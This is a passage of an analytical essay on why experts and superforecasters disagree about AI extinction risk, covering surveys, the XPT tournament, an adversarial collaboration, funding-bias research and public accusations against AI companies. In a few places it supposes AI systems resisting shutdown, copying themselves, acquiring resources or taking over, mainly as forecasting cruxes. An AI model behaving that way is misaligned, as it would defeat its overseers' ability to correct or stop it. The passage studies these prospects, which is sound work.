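If people who know the arguments for AI risk are more worried about it, the arguments may be good and the sceptics may not have learned them. Field's 2025 survey tested part of this idea. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. The respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

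Many respondents knew little about AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. "Scalable oversight", for example, refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else.

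Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the relationship is fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

A few people could have produced much of this correlation. The averages Field published for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of only seven. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded his project. As a group, they strongly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was two standard deviations above everyone else's, seven such people in a sample of 86 would create a correlation of about −0.2, even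 if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other 79.

Selection could also create the pattern without anyone learning anything persuasive. In the example of 1,000 readers, suppose the 240 who stay learn the field's vocabulary and the 760 who leave don't. Then 67% of the people who know the terms are convinced, compared with 5% of those who don't. The correlation is 0.66, far stronger than Field's, even though concern led people to learn the terms and nobody's opinion changed after the first reading. A third factor, such as a taste for philosophy or worried friends, could also produce both the concern and the knowledge of the terms.

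Field also tested whether reading warnings about technology raises concern. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither advanced general AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the differences between the passages were too small to distinguish from chance.

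This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics need only hear the arguments. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for months of study. A stronger test would use an AI safety course with more applicants than places and admit people by lottery. The organisers could record every applicant's estimates beforehand and ask for them again a year later, including from those who weren't admitted or dropped out. Comparing the people who won the lottery with those who lost would show how the course changed opinions, but not whether the change came from good arguments or from the company of worried classmates.

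The most concerned participants in Field's study knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of worrying because they didn't understand how AI systems work. That inference has the same weakness as the claim that sceptics are unconcerned because they haven't read the safety research.

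## Forecasting tournaments and scored predictions

Survey respondents don't have to answer the other side's arguments, and nobody pays them for being right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) changed both conditions. If superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's reasons, months of paid debate should have brought them closer.

### How the XPT worked

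Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered superforecasting research, ran the tournament with colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022. His team advertised on the EA Forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". Applicants had to be able to spend at least three hours a week forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how much participants did and how accurate they were.

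The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts. Two analysts judged who was an expert from publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology and generalist existential-risk researchers.

The debate had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, read one another's reasons and revised their forecasts. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

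Paying forecasters for accuracy is easy when the answer will be known in two years, but impractical when it won't be known until 2100. For distant questions, the institute paid participants partly for how well they predicted each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that careful people reasoning from the same evidence should reach similar answers, so predicting those answers requires careful thought too. The method can't penalise an error that everyone shares, and it rewards people who know the other participants well.

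At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. "Extinction" included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, so the experts' estimates were nearly six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

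Four months of discussion did little to close the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. The groups agreed more about what to do, and both gave the largest share to AI when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

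### Explaining the gap by jobs and status

TeddyW (2023) argued in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an EA Forum post, that everyone should revise their views on AI risk because Tetlock's earlier research had shown that superforecasters predict significantly better than experts. One commenter replied that the best-known comparison had combined the superforecasters' forecasts with a purpose-built algorithm but the experts' with a thinly traded prediction market. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Another commenter pointed out that the Samotsvety forecasters, who had an excellent record, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. A takeover needn't kill everyone, but 25% is still far higher than the 0.38% estimate for extinction.

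Another commenter argued that the experts were the biased ones, because people who work on AI safety have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger when their jobs and place in society depend on the risk being high. One person replied that the tournament had recruited AI experts in general, not safety workers in particular, but later became less sure. Others said that anyone who wanted money and fame could find many better careers, and that safety researchers had skills other employers wanted.

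In the most useful reply, a commenter agreed that such motives might account for part of the gap but wanted further evidence, because the same kind of explanation can be given for the opposing view and for other dangers. AI developers benefit when the public thinks their products are safe, so motivated reasoning can also explain why they play the risk down. The explanation applies equally to nuclear war or climate change, since experts on any danger gain from public alarm about it.

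A critic could have used bias to explain almost any result. If the AI experts had given 0.38% and the superforecasters 3%, the critic could have said that the experts were protecting their field and the forecasters wanted attention. This illustrates Alexander's complaint that possible biases are too easy to find.

A critic who wants to use a bias explanation as evidence has to predict the direction and size of the effect before anyone looks at the answers. For example, a critic could predict that people who earn their living from AI risk will give estimates at least three times as high as those of equally informed people who don't. If the two groups then gave the same estimates, the critic would be wrong. The size matters because a motive could be real and still explain very little. If it raised the experts' estimates by a fifth, removing it would lower their 3% to 2.5%, still more than six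 times the superforecasters' figure.

The XPT's results allow a rough test of the explanation about jobs. If the rewards of working on AI risk caused the gap over AI, the gap should be smaller for dangers where specialists have less to gain from predicting extinction. Few careers in nuclear policy depend on nuclear war killing everyone. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.074%. That is a ratio of 7.4, almost the same as the 7.9 for AI.

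Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This pattern suggests a cause that isn't specific to AI, such as differences in how participants view unprecedented events or use small probabilities. A critic who replied that existential risk researchers gain from high estimates of every catastrophic risk would be changing the explanation to fit the result.

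Researchers in industry and academia had the same median estimate in the ESPAI, which also counts against the opposite accusation, that developers play the risk down for money. If they did, we would expect lower estimates from industry.

### Selection, anchoring and dropout

Commenters also suggested that the experts and superforecasters in the XPT were different kinds of people. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI risk is a major concern in that movement.

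This explanation can be checked for size. Suppose that every expert who had been to a meetup gave extinction from AI at least 3%. They would still be a minority, so the median would reach 3% only if enough of the other experts also gave 3% or more. The share *f* of those others would have to satisfy

0.42 + 0.58 × *f* ≥ 0.5

which means that *f* must be at least 14%. If experts who avoid meetups think like superforecasters who avoid them, then about one in seven of those superforecasters should also have given 3% or more. If far fewer did, meetups can't account for the whole gap. The 42% covers experts of every kind, so a proper test would use the figure for AI experts alone.

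One commenter objected that selection affects both groups, because a forecaster who thought the risk was high might have left forecasting to work on AI safety. Such moves would raise the experts' median and lower the superforecasters', and both changes would widen the gap. Unlike the argument about motives, then, this objection doesn't reverse the prediction.

It is harder to derive a prediction from anchoring. The organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most of them around 5%, and a commenter suggested that the experts had stayed close to these while the superforecasters felt freer to depart from them. Both groups had the same list, so this explanation needs separate evidence that superforecasters resist anchors better. The list could also have lowered the answers of people who would otherwise have written 20%. The institute's odds-format experiment showed how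 easily the public's answers change, but it included neither group.

A suggestion about dropout is a better example of an argument for bias. About 51% of the experts left the tournament early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that arguing with strangers about the end of the world was an odder choice for an expert than for someone who already forecasts as a hobby. The experts who stayed might therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

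The commenter predicted that the experts would score higher on openness in a personality test than the superforecasters, and that the difference between worried and unworried participants would be even larger. The organisers could also recruit academics from unrelated fields to spend the same number of hours on the questions. If the commenter is right, those who agreed to take part would also give high estimates. Either test could show that the explanation is wrong.

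### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Some critics thought the arguments didn't get a fair hearing in the XPT. Scott Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments before and couldn't absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others suspected that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

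The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants or approved their selection.

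The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this century the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Everyone debated on a private forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

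The table gives the median forecasts. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
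| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Only part of the small movement in the second row was due to argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave the public and political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were taking more interest than these participants had expected.

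Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most work this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Many sceptics expected serious harm eventually, but over a thousand years rather than the next few decades.

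Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of this disagreement to more basic differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of animals after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants and staff proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points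 to about 21.5 on average.

Probability theory limits how far such questions can move a sceptic. People who reason consistently can't expect their future estimates to be higher on average than their present one. A sceptic who now says 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise the estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% accounts for all of the 0.1%. This limit follows from the low estimate, though an outsider might mistake it for stubbornness.

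### How well the collaboration tested the explanations

Lack of engagement now looks like a poor explanation for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics relied on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, but acknowledge that some deeper understanding might take longer to develop.

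The organisers' choice of participants also limits the result. An XPT participant who had been persuaded that the risk was 5% wouldn't have qualified as a sceptic, and the concerned participants were people the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The project therefore shows that committed people can understand each other and still disagree, but it doesn't show how people without a firm opinion would respond to the same eight weeks.

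The study wasn't designed to test the explanation about jobs and status. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, which is slight evidence against that explanation, but their reports were anonymous, and a median of 20% would still justify plenty of jobs in AI safety. The researchers mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason people changed their forecasts so little. Different priors could also produce these forecasts, for the reasons Little gave, and the differences in outlook suggest that priors explain a good deal.

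For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, or it could be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. They published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

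The XPT's organisers also offer a bias explanation. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong soon. If so, the bias should be larger for distant events. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

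Both findings have other explanations. An unbiased forecaster who thinks today's AI is harmless but much more capable AI could be deadly would make the same pattern of forecasts. Overestimating other people's concern is a real error, but it doesn't show that the forecasts about AI are wrong. The theory should also apply to sceptics, who face no more risk of embarrassment in 2100 than anyone else.

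Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts, leaves a similar doubt. In both groups, the people who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters scored better overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come from knowing their colleagues.

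### Scores on the questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three of the four AI questions concerned language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

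| What happened | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by AI experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts' expectations over the superforecasters'. The experts did better on AI, though the results surprised them too. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depend heavily on the rapid improvement of language models, and if they amount to a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

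The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, which is evidence against a general bias towards expecting little change. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts on climate technology were even more optimistic, forecasting $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. The experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

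A narrower explanation fits better, which is that some participants thought recent AI advances were mostly hype. One XPT participant later wrote that they had forgotten intelligent people held this view and had been unprepared to argue with them. Superforecasters who held it in 2022 were wrong about the next three years, but that error doesn't by itself establish a bias, because the view may have been a reasonable inference from decades of exaggerated promises about AI.

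Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. These scores support neither TeddyW's case for deferring to superforecasters nor a general preference for experts.

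The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. With only 169 participants, however, a true correlation as weak as 0.1 would usually go undetected.

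AI has passed further milestones since the institute scored these questions. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from datasets, and that one system now ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. Williams reported that in November an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. None of these milestones was an XPT question, so they don't change the scores, but they make it less likely that the earlier surprises were a brief burst of progress.

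### Why short-run accuracy is weak evidence about extinction

It's tempting to conclude that because the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, their estimate of extinction is also too low. The inference has some force, since AI that arrives sooner has more time to do harm before 2100. But an estimate of extinction combines at least two judgments:

chance of extinction from AI = chance that very capable AI arrives × chance that it then kills everyone

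Benchmark results are evidence mainly about the first judgment, and the groups disagree mostly about the second. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at most work by 2100. If the speed of AI's arrival didn't affect the risk, raising that chance to 100% could increase the sceptics' risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

After the XPT, the institute also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 and to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster had earlier put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.225%, and now gave 1%. The median expert's estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The later question used a slightly different definition of extinction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they also suggest that accepting the experts' view of AI progress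 would raise a superforecaster's estimate several-fold, and that the experts' estimate would still be about six times as high.

A good record on short-range questions may also reflect a skill that doesn't carry over to long-range ones. Most research on forecasting covers events within two years. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". An AI system that outscored every superforecaster on short-range questions would have no record on long-range ones either.

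The rule of always predicting no change did well because most of the unlikely events in the short-run questions didn't happen. Applied to extinction, the rule would predict survival every year and have a perfect score until the year everyone died. Scores on ordinary questions don't show whether a forecaster expects survival for good reasons or only because they always expect things to stay the same.

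Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. The superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.62% chance that humanity survives to 2100, and the experts' estimate implies 97%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, so even 78 years of survival would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the ratio for the four years since the tournament would be about 1.001.

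More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would again favour the experts on the speed of progress, but would add little evidence about the danger. METR's tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown should be more informative, because participants on both sides said in advance what their estimates would be if the systems can. If the tests show this and the sceptics change their estimates by less than they predicted, their critics will have better evidence of bias than a theory about jobs.

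## Accusations of motive in the public dispute

For about 25 years, medical researchers have measured how much money distorts results in their field by comparing clinical trials that drug companies paid for with trials that had other funding. Nobody has evidence this good about the motives of people who argue over AI, but these comparisons show what it would look like.

### A bias that researchers have measured

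Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies with others. The company-funded studies reported results favourable to the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 company trials did. About one in five of those 64 favourable results would then be due to something connected with the funding. That justifies a moderate discount, but ignoring company trials altogether would throw away a lot of good evidence.

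Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference. The reviewers found company trials no worse than others at assigning patients fairly or reporting all their outcomes, and somewhat better at concealing who was taking which drug. But the written conclusions agreed with the results less often in company trials than in other trials.

The ratio alone doesn't prove that funding caused the difference, because companies might choose more promising drugs to test, or weaker drugs to compare them with. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both. To remove these effects, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better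 in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the dataset, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

Most of this effect came from selective publication. A sponsored trial was more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom found no evidence that sponsors had chosen doses or patients to favour their drugs. Selective publication could have biased the evidence even if every doctor involved had judged the results honestly, so a critic who blamed wishful thinking would have mistaken the cause of a real bias.

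*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers could measure this bias because most trial reports declare who paid for them, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. The papers in the Cochrane review covered more than 8,000 trials. Everyone also agreed in advance on the direction of the suspected bias, since a company gains when its own drug looks good. The critics would have been wrong if company-funded trials had been no more favourable than the others.

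A figure can mean very little without an independent comparison group. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. But all of these trials had some industry money, and trials often become highly cited because the treatment worked, so the 92% doesn't show how often independent researchers would have reached the same result.

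There is no series of trials to compare for opinions on extinction from AI, and accusers disagree about which way an AI company's money biases opinion. Readers can still check parts of these accusations. The exceptions Scott Alexander makes for bias arguments suggest asking whether listeners learn something new from an accusation, whether anyone has measured the bias, and whether a less biased source exists. He also complains that possible biases are too easy to find, which suggests asking what facts would show that the accuser is wrong.

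### Whether companies warn of danger for their own benefit

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company at its competitors' expense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's AI safety law.

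More people made accusations of this kind in 2026, as the companies' warnings grew stronger and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In July, Crilly's *Security expert* (2026) reported one expert's opinion that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype". In September, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in which analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight.

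Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects all of these explanations. According to the advertising theory, companies warn that AI could kill everyone so that customers will think it clever enough to run their business. Alexander replies that the people now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology.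 In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he already hoped that AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

This refutes the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares, but not the more modest suspicion that a company chooses when to publicise a danger it sincerely believes in. Sincere beliefs can also be profitable. Investors and customers may have preferred companies whose founders already talked this way, much as the lawyer in Ballantyne's example looked for an expert who already agreed.

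Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a paper on the 2024 ESPAI that AI Impacts posted in September 2026. Of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It is unclear whether this is an increase from 2023, because Alexander doesn't say which version of the question he is quoting. Most versions had a median of 5% that year, but the one about humans' inability to control advanced AI already had a median of 10%.

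These outside experts make the accusation less important. Someone who distrusts the companies can rely on academics instead, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction in the 2023 ESPAI was the same as that of researchers in industry. Even if every corporate warning were advertising, that person would have no reason to change their estimate. They would still have to allow for the survey's weaknesses, such as who replied and how respondents were asked for a number.

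Alexander also lists people who left AI companies and then warned about the danger, among them Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon. Their warnings are good evidence against the advertising theory, because several of them gave up a lot of money or risked doing so. But the list can't show how common alarm is, since employees who leave for other reasons seldom make the news. Alexander also claims that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, belonged to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak about the risks.

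### Opposite explanations for the same warnings

The charge is harder to test when it concerns regulation, because critics can interpret both support for regulation and opposition to it as self-interest. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, argued that the rules Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for would be expensive to follow and would probably protect leading companies from start-ups. They also noted that large American companies had lobbied to exempt their general-purpose AI from Europe's strictest rules.

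The two observations are consistent if the companies want rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. A critic who believes this should be able to predict which laws a company would support. A company trying to keep out small competitors should oppose exempting them, so Anthropic's support for California's exemption is evidence against the charge. The evidence is modest, because the law may have cost a company of Anthropic's size little, and supporting it may have been good publicity.

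In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno made almost the opposite complaint to the one about advertising. According to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026), Moreno wrote to Amodei that he couldn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans for their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He accused Amodei of an instinct to "wreak havoc" on public discussion, and cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Investors were then discussing valuing the company at nearly $2 trillion.

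The critics quoted by the Associated Press suspect that Amodei's warnings help Anthropic sell its shares, while Moreno sees the same warnings as a reason not to buy the shares. President Trump has given a third explanation for them, calling talk of the risk a hoax designed to help China.

Share prices could help settle part of this dispute. Once an AI company's shares trade publicly, economists could compare them with the shares of similar companies on days when the company issued an unexpected warning. If warnings work as advertising, the company's shares should tend to do better than the others on those days. If they do worse, the charge that the warnings are advertising would become much less plausible. The results wouldn't prove what executives intended, because a company can misjudge what will help it.

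Anthropic has also faced government restrictions. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes a six-month period that began with a 19,000-word warning essay and ended with a "White House shutdown". According to material published with Crilly's article, the United States put export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after it added safeguards. If the warnings were advertising and helped bring about these restrictions, they also hurt the company's business. But the order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the restrictions, or that Anthropic expected them.

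### Whether people paid to build AI play down the danger

Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to "sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear.

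Coxon accuses people with a salary at stake of seeing the danger and understating it in public. The more usual accusation is that they can't bring themselves to see it. An anonymous survey of developers could help tell these explanations apart, because their anonymous estimates would be higher than their public ones if they were only being careful in public, but would also be low if their salaries had distorted their beliefs.

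In the ESPAI, the medians for industry and academia were equal, which counts against the usual accusation, though "industry" includes many researchers whose employers have little to do with the most advanced AI. Some developers also give high estimates openly. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But Nanda works on safety, so his opinion is weak evidence of what colleagues who make AI more capable believe. Amodei's 25% is more relevant because he runs a company that sells AI.

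Coxon did provide new information by reporting what his colleagues told him privately. But he didn't name them or say how many there were, and nobody else can check the conversations. Amodei later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His statement makes it more credible that senior people share Coxon's fear, but it doesn't confirm that they hide it.

An independent organisation could measure the difference Coxon describes by asking a random half of a company's staff for signed estimates and the other half for anonymous ones. The staff would have to trust the organisation's promise of anonymity, and they might not.

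Coxon's motives can be questioned too. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning. A critic could reply that his post received 24 million views and made him famous. The loss of money is better evidence of his motives, because he could hardly have counted on the fame.

Alexander makes a bias argument of his own in passing. After describing Hinton and Bengio's concern, he adds that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. LeCun dismissed such fears for years before founding that company, although he was working for Meta at the time. The timing argument Alexander uses to defend Amodei therefore partly applies to LeCun too.

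Schneier and Sanders attribute a different motive to Hinton and Bengio, suggesting that years of battling doubters have left them strongly attached to the belief that AI can keep improving without limit. Pride in deep learning is supposed to explain why two of its inventors are worried, and ownership of an AI company why the third, LeCun, isn't. If all three had held the opposite opinions, a critic could have said that Hinton and Bengio were defending their life's work and that LeCun was advertising his product.

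### The argument over wishful thinking

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Some readers objected to how it treats disagreement. After its main argument, the book addresses common counterarguments for readers who aren't yet convinced. One critic in an online discussion thought this passage treated any remaining disagreement as motivated. The critic accepted that some of it would be, but complained that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed unable to imagine a sincere and rational opponent.

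A defender replied that the authors don't accuse any particular reader of motivated reasoning. According to the defender, they only think the argument so far is sufficient and want to tell readers that its most important part is over. The defender added that a writer who wants to explain something well has to consider how readers might go wrong, then asked which strong counterargument the book had failed to address. The critic left that for another discussion and said the exchange had raised worries about how the whole community reasons. The defender had similar worries about the critic.

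Both had a point. Authors may reasonably warn readers that nobody likes to believe in their own extinction. But readers already know this, and the warning gives no measure of how strong the effect is. Herd's estimates of compounding bias are among the few attempts to quantify the problem, but they are largely guesses and apply to both sides.

If disagreement is itself treated as a sign of wishful thinking, everyone who rejects the argument is disqualified, so we also can't ask anyone less biased, only people who accept it. This is the dogmatic dismissal that Ballantyne describes. The critic does little better by drawing a conclusion about an entire community from one conversation.

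A more specific theory could be proved wrong. If sceptics underestimate the danger because they want the cures and wealth that AI might bring, they should be more realistic about dangers that offer no such reward, such as nuclear war. But the XPT's superforecasters were also much less worried than specialists about extinction from nuclear war, and hope for AI's benefits can't explain that difference. A general wish not to die could, but it would have to be stronger in superforecasters than in nuclear experts, who presumably want to live just as much.

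Critics make a similar accusation against people who warn about AI risk. Schneier and Sanders quote the historian David C. Brock, who calls fears of superintelligence "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with existing suffering. One reader of their essay noticed that it also mentions Elon Musk's opinions on voting and population, which have nothing to do with AI, and took this as an attempt to discredit the concern by association.

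Another participant in the discussion of the book, who had spent years studying cognitive bias, suggested always naming the biases on both sides. People who warn of extinction may want to be proved right or to stay loyal to their friends, but many of them love technology and would be delighted to find a good argument that AI is safe. The participant therefore thought that motivated reasoning probably leads people to dismiss the risk more often than to exaggerate it. This is a judgment about motives by someone on one side of the dispute, though a more careful one than usual. The participant added that people could avoid the accusation altogether by saying that the question is difficult and examining the arguments closely.

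### Dismissals and pressure on staff

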